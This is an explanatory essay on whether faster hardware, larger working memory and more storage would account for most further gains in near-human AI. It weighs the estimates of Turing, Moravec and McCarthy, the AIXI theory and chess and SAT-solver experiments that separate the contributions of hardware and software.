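# Is machine intelligence limited mainly by hardware? Speed, working memory and storage

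## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a physical machine and the programs and learned numbers that run on it. Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two holds AI back. Some think machines have mostly lacked calculating power and memory, while others think nobody has yet found the right program. The disagreement matters for predicting how quickly an AI with nearly human ability would surpass humans, because buying a bigger machine and discovering a better method involve different costs and delays.

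The hardware claim is that once an AI comes close to human ability, more memory and faster hardware would account for most of its further gains in intelligence. Its designers would need few new ideas. They could run much the same program on a better machine, and it would solve harder problems because it could calculate more, think faster, hold more in mind at once and remember more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the claim in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He shared the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that early AI had failed for lack of computing power. He also argued that human-level AIs "would still get smarter if processor speed continued to increase", even if nobody improved their software and they learned no new skills. After a few doublings, they would amount to a "weak superintelligence", with roughly the abilities of a human brain at a much higher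 speed. This falls short of the full claim because it concerns only speed, and it counts a mind with the same abilities as smarter if it works faster, which a critic might not accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) comes closer. It argues that getting from human-level AI to an AI much smarter than all of humanity combined would probably take years or decades, because the improvements needed are immense and hardware capacity would limit them.

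### Four parts

The claim combines four things that a better machine might supply: processing power, speed, working memory and long-term storage. Any of them could matter a great deal while the others matter little.

Processing power is how much calculation a machine can do per second across all its processors. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. Compute is the number of these operations a task uses. If this part of the claim is right, an AI that can use many more operations on a problem will solve problems it could not solve before.

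Speed here means how quickly a system can carry out steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand processors can examine a thousand chess positions at once, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which every line depends on the line above it. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 times a second with a microprocessor's two billion cycles a second. A brain can perform not much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to do most of its work in parallel.

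Working memory is the small amount of information a person or program keeps available and works with during a task. According to the extract, people can hold four or five chunks. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one item, such as a familiar word. Bostrom expected machines to have larger working memories, and thought they might intuitively grasp relationships that people can only work through laboriously. He also warned against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. A chip holds bytes ready for a processor, but a program with billions of bytes available may still be unable to bring together the few that are relevant.

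Long-term storage is information kept beyond the present task. One estimate in the same extract puts the contents of an adult brain at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone holds. But Bostrom thought it unclear whether anyone fills the brain's available space in a lifetime. A large store is of little use without recall, which means finding the right item and using it. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) allowed that a machine might be superintelligent because it had a very large memory, provided it could also index and retrieve information efficiently and reliably. He found it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence.

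*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks how an AI's performance *p* changes when its quantity of hardware *h* increases and its algorithms stay approximately the same. An experiment could settle the question in this form. If *p* grows faster than *h*, then when a machine matches a person's performance at the same cost, doubling its hardware will produce more than twice the person's performance. If *p* grows much more slowly than *h*, the same doubling will add little. AI Impacts wrote that it did not know which would hold for a general AI.

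### The machine

The processor does the calculating. For AI, developers mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many thousands of multiplications at the same time. For example, the B200, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. Fast memory sits next to the processor, about 190 gigabytes on a B200, and loses its contents when the power goes off. A disk, now usually a solid-state drive, keeps its contents without power. It holds several terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and costs much less per byte, but it is slow.

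Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. On a B200 it is about 8 terabytes per second, so the chip can read its entire fast memory in roughly 0.024 seconds. A good solid-state drive, at 10 gigabytes per second, would take 19 seconds to deliver the same data. Even with the fast memory, the processor could perform about 250 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, so a program that uses each byte only once or twice will leave most of the processor idle.

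### A language model in the same terms

Most of the present argument is about large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

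The weights are the numbers that this arithmetic uses, and they hold the model's skills and knowledge. They begin as random values. In training, the program predicts the next token in a huge body of text, measures its error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A further stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights according to whether the model's answers receive a reward. Inference means using the finished model to produce answers, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

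A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on one B200. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, so the processor could produce about 14,000 tokens a second if computation were the only limit. But to produce a single token it must also read all 140 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 17 thousandths of a second. One user therefore gets at most about 57 tokens a second. The operator can use the idle processing capacity by answering hundreds of users together, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. The chip therefore has a lot of processing power but only moderate speed on any one answer. Adding a second chip of the same kind can double the number of users served without making any single answer arrive sooner.

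The context window is the maximum length of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the question, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far, including the intermediate steps of its chain of thought. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, spoke of windows of a million tokens in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words.

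Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, looks back at earlier tokens and combines what they contain. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, with query *q*, it multiplies *q* with the key *k<sub>i</sub>* of each token *i* up to and including the current one, term by term, and adds up the products. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of the lists, gives a score:

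*s<sub>i</sub>* = (*q* · *k<sub>i</sub>*) / √*d*

The model then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, *a<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*), multiplies each value by its share, and adds up the results. When the current token is "it", a trained model may give a large share to the noun that "it" stands for. Every layer does this many times, and the machine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

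The context window roughly corresponds to human working memory and the weights to long-term memory, but the comparison cannot be exact. If every token counted as a chunk, a model with a million-token window would have 200,000 times the working memory of a person who can hold five chunks, and nobody has proposed that such a model is anywhere near 200,000 times as intelligent.

### Where hardware ends and software begins

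Hardware here means the physical machine: processors, memory chips and the links between them. Software means everything somebody could change while keeping the same machine, including the model's architecture, the training method, the data, the learned weights and the surrounding program.

Weights are distinct from the hardware that stores them, although a model can't run unless its weights fit in the available memory. The same chips could later hold different weights and give a much better or much worse model. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if one AI excels in some field, others could load its program or "synaptic weight-matrix" and immediately perform at the same level, without repeating the training. A person's knowledge can't be separated from the brain in this way, because the connections that store it are part of the tissue that does the thinking.

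Compute is an amount of calculation, not a machine. A developer can get more of it by using better chips, using more chips, or running the same chips for longer. Using more compute in training also produces different weights, so hardware can help produce what is by definition better software. Bostrom's frozen AIs, which keep the same weights on a faster machine, are therefore a narrower case than a new model trained by the old method on ten times the compute.

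Whether Amodei's own view counts as the hardware claim depends on where the line between hardware and software is drawn. He told Patel that he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he first wrote down in 2017. It says that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. They are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two methods for keeping the arithmetic numerically stable. The data, the objective and the numerical methods are all software on the definition above, although people often take the hypothesis for the hardware claim. A person can agree with every item on the list and still deny that better hardware alone would produce most of the gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay draws the line elsewhere. It counts gains from more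 data as constrained by hardware, because processing the data takes machines.

### What "intelligence" refers to

In people, general intelligence means the common factor behind scores on different mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. This is a statistical finding about how people differ, and it does not by itself identify a mechanism in the brain. Fluid intelligence is the narrower ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Psychologists contrast it with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up.

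Some of the appeal of the hardware claim comes from extending this research to machines. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested, as a working hypothesis, that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantitative, physiological ways. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took those differences to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate, retrievable long-term memories, which is close to the list above. He did not think it followed that machines would become cleverer by having more of these. His example was digit span, the number of digits a child can repeat back. It correlates well with a child's other intellectual abilities, but the task is trivial for even a very limited computer.

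People use "general intelligence" much more loosely for machines, to mean competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adopts a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from some 70 others, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition suits machines because it does not require them to think as people do, but it does not specify how capable an AI must be to count as human-level. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, tried to set that level by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests to ten equally weighted abilities and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage among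 the worst deficits. Different weights would change the totals. Anthropic has set its own target for powerful AI much higher, at the intellectual level of Nobel Prize winners. "Close to human ability" can therefore describe quite different machines, and a system may far exceed most people in one respect while lacking something that every child has.

### The rival claim

The opposing view is that people have not yet found the right program, and that a better machine running the wrong one will mostly produce the same failures sooner. McCarthy held that AI programs already had "plenty of speed and memory", and that computers from thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them. He also argued that when a computer succeeds by brute calculation, using an enormous amount of computation to do what a person does, its designers have not understood the mechanism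 that would do the job efficiently.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a present-day version of the argument in November 2025. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. People also learn mathematics and programming reliably, though evolution cannot have prepared them for either. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could in principle find. He granted that more compute still helps anyone who wants to build the very best system, and that matching human neurons might prove harder than he expects if they do more computing than scientists suppose.

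## What it means for hardware to be the main limit

People who call hardware the main limit on AI can mean three different things, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. Some mean that no program, however good, could reach a given ability without a certain amount of hardware. Others mean that a developer would gain more by spending money on better hardware than on a search for better methods. Still others mean that better hardware explains most of the progress so far.

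A self-driving car needs a better computer than an Atari, to use an example from *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post about chess programs. But suppose every new car in the last ten years has had a fast enough computer. Then all the progress in self-driving over those years came from better programs, and the next improvement probably will too.

A company that sells weather forecasts could improve them by renting twice as many processors, or by paying mathematicians for a year to find a method that is twice as fast. If the processors cost less, hardware is the cheapest next improvement, even though the mathematicians could have reached the same accuracy on the old machines and even if they produced most of the company's earlier gains. A competitor may have made nearly all its progress by buying processors, but if its forecasts now fail mainly because it lacks measurements at sea, more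 hardware would add little.

To say that hardware is the main limit on a nearly human AI is mostly to say that adding hardware would improve it more than spending the same resources on new ideas, and that this would remain true from the human level to well beyond it. Proof that human-level AI needs some minimum of processing power would not establish this, because an AI that already exists has met the minimum. Past progress is better evidence, but only if the conditions that made hardware effective still hold.

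### Hardware and software as two inputs

Economists describe a factory's output as a production function of inputs such as machines and workers. A similar function for AI would be *A* = *F*(*H*, *S*), where *A* is ability, *H* is the amount of hardware and *S* is the quality of the software. The marginal gain from hardware is the extra ability from a small increase in *H* while *S* stays the same. Adding hardware is the cheaper way to improve ability when its marginal gain per dollar is larger than that of software.

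The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily hardware and software can replace each other. The change in hardware's marginal gain as more hardware is added depends on this. σ is the percentage change in the ratio *S*/*H* that accompanies a one per cent change in the ratio of hardware's marginal gain to software's, with ability held constant. If σ is high, a developer can replace a lot of hardware with better software before the remaining hardware becomes much more valuable. If σ is low, the scarcer input quickly becomes the main limit.

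The usual formula for a constant elasticity is

*A* = [*a H*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) *S*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of hardware. At σ = 1 the exponent 1/ρ has no value, and the limiting form *A* = *H*<sup>*a*</sup>*S*<sup>1−*a*</sup> takes its place. Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so that ability is also 1. More hardware with the same software then gives the following abilities.

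| Elasticity σ | Hardware doubled | Hardware multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

The three cases differ little after one doubling but greatly after ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, ability can never exceed 2 unless both the hardware and the software improve. With an elasticity of 2, improving either one alone could raise ability without limit.

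The effect of more hardware also depends on how much hardware and software a system already has. With the elasticity still at 0.5, a system with good software but a poor machine (*S* = 10, *H* = 1) has an ability of 1.82, and doubling its hardware raises that to 3.33, a gain of 83%. A system with poor software but a large machine (*S* = 1, *H* = 10) has the same ability, but doubling its hardware raises it only to 1.90, a gain of 5%. So two people can agree on the whole function and still disagree about what more hardware would do, because they disagree about which input is scarce now.

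Nobody has a natural unit for software quality or intelligence, and the elasticity in the formula may not stay constant as systems improve. Economists have tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research, with results covered later. The formula is useful here because it shows that an experiment has to change one input while holding the other constant.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess suits such an experiment because programs from different decades still run and Elo ratings measure their strength on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in their games, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 chips built for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850.

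*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how powerful a computer Kasparov's opponent would have needed if it had run a modern program. Its author took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of the conventional type, and limited how many positions it could examine. He ran 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of Stockfish and against older programs whose ratings he knew. He then used old speed tests to work out which processors could have examined that many positions in the time tournament rules allow.

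The chess program Stockfish was rated about 3,400 at 2019 computer speeds. It played at Kasparov's level when slowed to 68 million instructions per second, and a 1994 Intel 486 desktop processor could manage about 70 million. With the right program, a desktop computer might therefore have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and earlier programs was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of between 100 and 1,000 in compute. This is called a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware could already support better play than the programs of the time achieved.

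The test simulated a 486 rather than running Stockfish on a real one, and it assumed a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine. The conversion also somewhat overstates how many positions old processors could examine. By the post's figures, a Pentium of the mid-1990s examined about 20 positions per million instructions, and a recent AMD chip about 47. Correcting for that factor of two would make the date perhaps a year and a half later, and the desk computer would still be level with or ahead of Deep Blue.

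The result is strong evidence against the idea that computer chess needed only faster machines to improve, but it doesn't show that hardware was unnecessary. On the still slower computers of the 1980s, the modern program's advantage shrank, because no method can do much with so few steps. Extra speed also helps most when a program has little to begin with. When enthusiasts tested the program Houdini 3, doubling the positions it examined per move from 2,000 to 4,000 gained it about 300 points, while doubling them from two million to four million gained it about 80.

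The effect of the reverse swap, running an old program on a new computer, was harder to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a match on a modern machine between a current Stockfish and Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The modern computer clearly did not make up for the old program's weakness, but the rating of a program that loses every game can't be measured, so the match could not show how much the new hardware had helped.

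The same author then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Over those years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, which is three doublings. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one, so better programming had the same effect as about five doublings of hardware speed.

The old version gained 189 points from the eightfold speed-up. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences. The author concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress, but those percentages are the share of the software gap that the faster machine closed. The total progress from 2013 to 2021 includes both the software gap and the hardware gain. If the two add up, hardware's share is 23 to 33%. All the games lasted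 30 seconds or less, and longer ones might give a different split.

Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, that chess programs owed a decade of progress entirely to faster computers. He ran Komodo 8, then the top-rated program, on a smartphone against a leading 2006 program on a desktop computer. The phone took about 50 times as long as the desktop to search to the same depth. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and Silver was writing for ChessBase, which sells Komodo, but the handicap was so large that the result could overstate Komodo's strength considerably and still count against the players' claim.

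Together, these tests suggest that software has contributed at least as much as hardware to recent progress in chess. They are weaker evidence about AI in general. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can test an idea by looking further ahead. One would expect extra speed to help with such a problem, which makes the size of the software gains more surprising.

### Why credit cannot always be divided

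Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new programs and computers on another kind of problem. The programs, called solvers, decide whether any choice of values for a logical formula's variables makes it true. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 ran on both a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

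| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New hardware alone adds 13.7 percentage points, and new software alone adds 20.5. Together they add 69.2, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The share due to hardware depends on which change comes first. If the computer changes first, hardware accounts for 13.7 of the 69.2 points, or 20%. If the solvers change first, it accounts for 48.7 points, or 70%. The average of the two shares is 45%, but nothing about the machines or the programs makes that the correct figure.

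Some of this effect may come from the choice of problems. If many of them need about the same large amount of work, neither improvement alone will be enough to solve them, but the two together will. The test also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory on both machines, so it measures the benefit of faster hardware much better than the benefit of more memory.

The results for single solvers are harder to attribute to the scale. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won an international competition in 2019, was the best of the six on the new computer, with 195 problems, but on the old one it solved 77, fewer than both of its modern rivals. Fichte and colleagues could not firmly explain this, but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines. Which solver is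 best therefore depends on the computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* found something similar in chess, where programs built on neural networks can beat conventional ones on modern machines but lose much more of their strength on slow ones.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and programming tools, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for a long time. By 1989 researchers had the main algorithm for training them and had applied it to networks with many layers, but ordinary processors did the necessary multiplications largely one after another and spent much of their time waiting for memory. GPUs, which were developed to improve video game graphics, solved the problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned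 to recognise cats. A year later another group reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks needed both hardware and software to succeed. The algorithm had existed for decades and achieved little without suitable chips, and those chips would have done nothing for AI without the algorithm. In the terms of the production function, *S* depends on *H*, because researchers try out ideas on the machines they have and keep those that run well. Chip makers then design the next machines around the ideas that survived. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, which their makers have optimised for a different kind of arithmetic. The design may be obscure for good reason, but nobody can tell without a chip that suits it, and few companies will spend tens of millions of dollars on a chip for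 an unproven idea.

This weakens any claim that hardware accounts for a specific percentage of past progress in AI, and some improvements to language models make the problem worse because they help only at large scale. It affects claims about the next improvement less. A developer with a given machine and program can still buy a second machine and see what it adds.

### Unlimited computation

If hardware were the only thing missing, an infinitely powerful computer should be intelligent with hardly any program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents a mathematical theory of almost exactly this case. It defines an ideal agent called AIXI, which at each step acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, without knowing what kind of world it is in.

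AIXI deals with its ignorance by considering every computer program that might be generating its observations. It discards those that contradict what it has already seen and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more. Then it picks the plan that does best on the weighted average:

*p*\* = arg max<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> *V*(*p*, *q*)

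Here *p* is a plan for how to act after any possible history, *q* is a program that might be the world, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward the plan would earn in that world. The formula fits on one line and contains no knowledge of language, physics or people. Hutter claimed there are strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than one that follows it.

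No computer can carry it out, because the list of programs is infinite and some of them never finish. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps for each action. For programs of 1,000 bits, shorter than a text message, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Doubling the speed of the computer would let the agent consider programs one bit longer. Enough hardware would in principle be sufficient here, but each addition would help very little.

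The Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who concluded from this that "AI and AGI are trivial problems" if one lifts the need to be efficient. He reasoned that coping with limited time and space must therefore be critical to intelligence. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) suggests that a mind copes by combining several kinds of learning, each suited to a different kind of knowledge. These share intermediate results and help one another when one gets stuck. On this account, intelligence consists largely of ways to avoid calculation, and better software is what makes a machine with limited hardware intelligent, though more hardware would reduce the need for such software.

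Hutter had already argued that unlimited computation would not make every problem trivial. It would make perfect chess easy, he wrote, because the rules define the problem completely. Driving a car or surviving in nature would stay hard because nobody had stated precisely what the problem was. He offered AIXI as a precise statement. Developing it took theoretical work that a faster computer would not have replaced.

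The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so do AIXI's weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a bad choice of language can make the agent stick to an arbitrary plan as long as the plan's expected reward does not fall too close to zero. The agent explores too little to ever correct the mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another choice that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all. Even infinite hardware can therefore be useless if the language, which is part of the software, is badly chosen.

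"Unlimited" computation also means more than a very large amount of it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that by default no procedure can approach AIXI's choices by calculating for longer and longer and revising its answer. They did find such a procedure for an agent whose expected reward is within a margin, chosen in advance, of the best possible. An agent in the physical world would also need more than computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that if nobody can simulate an experiment accurately enough, for instance one on a living organism or an economy, the experiment takes as long as the organism or economy takes to respond.

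Part of the disagreement with Goertzel is about the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter define it by the goals an agent can achieve, and they deliberately leave out the computing resources the agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that two agents which behave identically therefore get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. By that definition, efficiency is not part of intelligence, and Goertzel has described an engineering problem. His conclusion is more convincing as a claim about machines that people could build. Those machines are all finite, and a method as wasteful as AIXI*tl* would need more computation than any of them could provide, so the amount of hardware needed for human-level ability depends on how good the software can be.

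## Brains as a yardstick for the processing power a machine needs

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level ability, so its speed and storage give a rough idea of how much hardware would be enough. Researchers have made such estimates since the first electronic computers. Their figures differ by factors of thousands or millions, and they have disagreed just as much about what would follow once the hardware existed.

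### Turing's storage estimate

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

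Turing based his estimate of the storage a machine would need on the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing favoured the lower values and thought that people use only a very small fraction of the space for higher kinds of thinking, and most of it to retain visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, roughly one 6,000th of the 10<sup>9</sup>, but he thought a store of 10<sup>7</sup> bits was already practicable.

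Turing did not expect speed to be an obstacle, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. That comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits, so he was imagining people filling the whole store by hand. He suggested instead writing a much smaller program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

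Computers had the storage Turing expected by 2000, when a good desktop had 128 megabytes of memory, or slightly more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. But no program of that time could do what he had predicted. Language models did it a quarter of a century later. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators took Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, for the human 56% of the time. At two bytes each, those weights fill about 6,500 times as much storage as Turing allowed. He may still have been right about the minimum storage needed, since nobody knows how small such a program could be.

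His remark about speed leaves out how many parts work at once. A computer of 1950 did one thing at a time, while a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working simultaneously, and parts a thousand times faster do not make up for having so many fewer of them.

### Moravec's millionfold gap

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) tried to measure that difference and concluded that AI researchers had about a millionth of the processing power they needed.

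He started from vision, because biologists understood its early stages fairly well. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as an image of a million points. He assumed the brain applies a series of simple operations to the image, such as detecting edges or motion. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he allowed for a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, since people ordinarily cannot see flicker faster than that. These assumptions give 10,000 operations on million-point images every second.

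Moravec compared this with the PDP-10, the computer he used as representative of major AI laboratories. Even with carefully written machine code, it needed at least 10 seconds to apply one simple operation to an image of 256 by 256 points. A million-point image is about 16 times larger, so one operation would take 160 seconds. In that time the human visual system would perform

10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

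operations of the same kind. Moravec then allowed for the possibility that a program would not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and reduced the gap to 100,000. He described this reduction as an order of magnitude, although it is a factor of 16.

His estimate for the whole brain used a different method. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, that can change about a thousand times a second. If they all change independently, the brain produces up to 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of new information a second. He put the power of a PDP-10 at 10<sup>7</sup> bits a second at most, by counting the different states it could reach in a second. The ratio is about four million, which he rounded to a million.

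Moravec compared AI with early aviation to argue that a millionfold increase in computing power would produce intelligence, which the arithmetic alone does not show. Flight is extremely difficult without a good power-to-weight ratio, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then refine a clumsy aeroplane. He wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only lacked the machines to run them, while researchers spent their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist. With more power, they could try the brute-force methods, compare them by experiment and learn from the results. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would have brought the price of computing power equivalent to a human brain's down to a million dollars by 1986.

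### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps vision, with good enough programs. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

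These opinions are compatible, because the right program might run on a PDP-10 and still be too hard to find without a bigger machine to experiment on.

McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and tested it with Moravec's own numbers. If seeing takes a thousand operations on a million-point image, at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 should have taken 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that a brute-force solution to vision should already be demonstrable.

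This is a good test because too little speed only delays the answer. A program that lacked only speed would still recognise the chair in a photograph after two days of calculation. But nobody could demonstrate this, because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply. Memory may have been part of the difficulty, since a million-point image with eight bits per point would have filled most of a PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of memory.

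McCarthy's test is a weaker objection to Moravec's argument about experiments. A researcher whose trials take two days each can run fewer than 200 a year, and finding the right operations might take many thousands. In that case, faster machines could be what researchers most need to find better software.

### The retina and the 2020s

Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based a new estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it performs a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for a whole brain, about a hundred times his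 figure from the 1970s.

Moravec based his memory estimate on synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 100 trillion of them, and he assumed that each stores one byte, for a total of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or 100 terabytes. This is near the top of the range Turing gave and almost a million times what Turing thought the imitation game would need. Moravec noticed that his estimates came to one byte of memory for each instruction per second, roughly the same ratio that computers had kept throughout their history.

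He predicted that machines with this much power would be cheap by the 2020s, by which he meant about $1,000. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and carried out a few times 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue's special chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> ordinary instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so almost any result would have fitted his estimate. The slowed-down Stockfish played at the same level as Deep Blue with about 1/40,000 as many instructions a second, so by Moravec's reasoning Kasparov would have been using less than a millionth of his brain.

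In the journal's published discussion, Anders Sandberg questioned extrapolating from the retina to the brain, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. That would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times too large, although Sandberg mistakenly said it would be too small. His own rough calculation, from spikes passing between groups of cortical neurons, gave 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones and should favour whatever calculates most in a given space.

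### Whether processing power had set the pace

Moravec (1998) also argued from history, writing in *Power and Presence* that the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper, but research budgets shrank and laboratories bought many small machines instead of a few large ones. The power available to each program rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 1997, and programs suddenly began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

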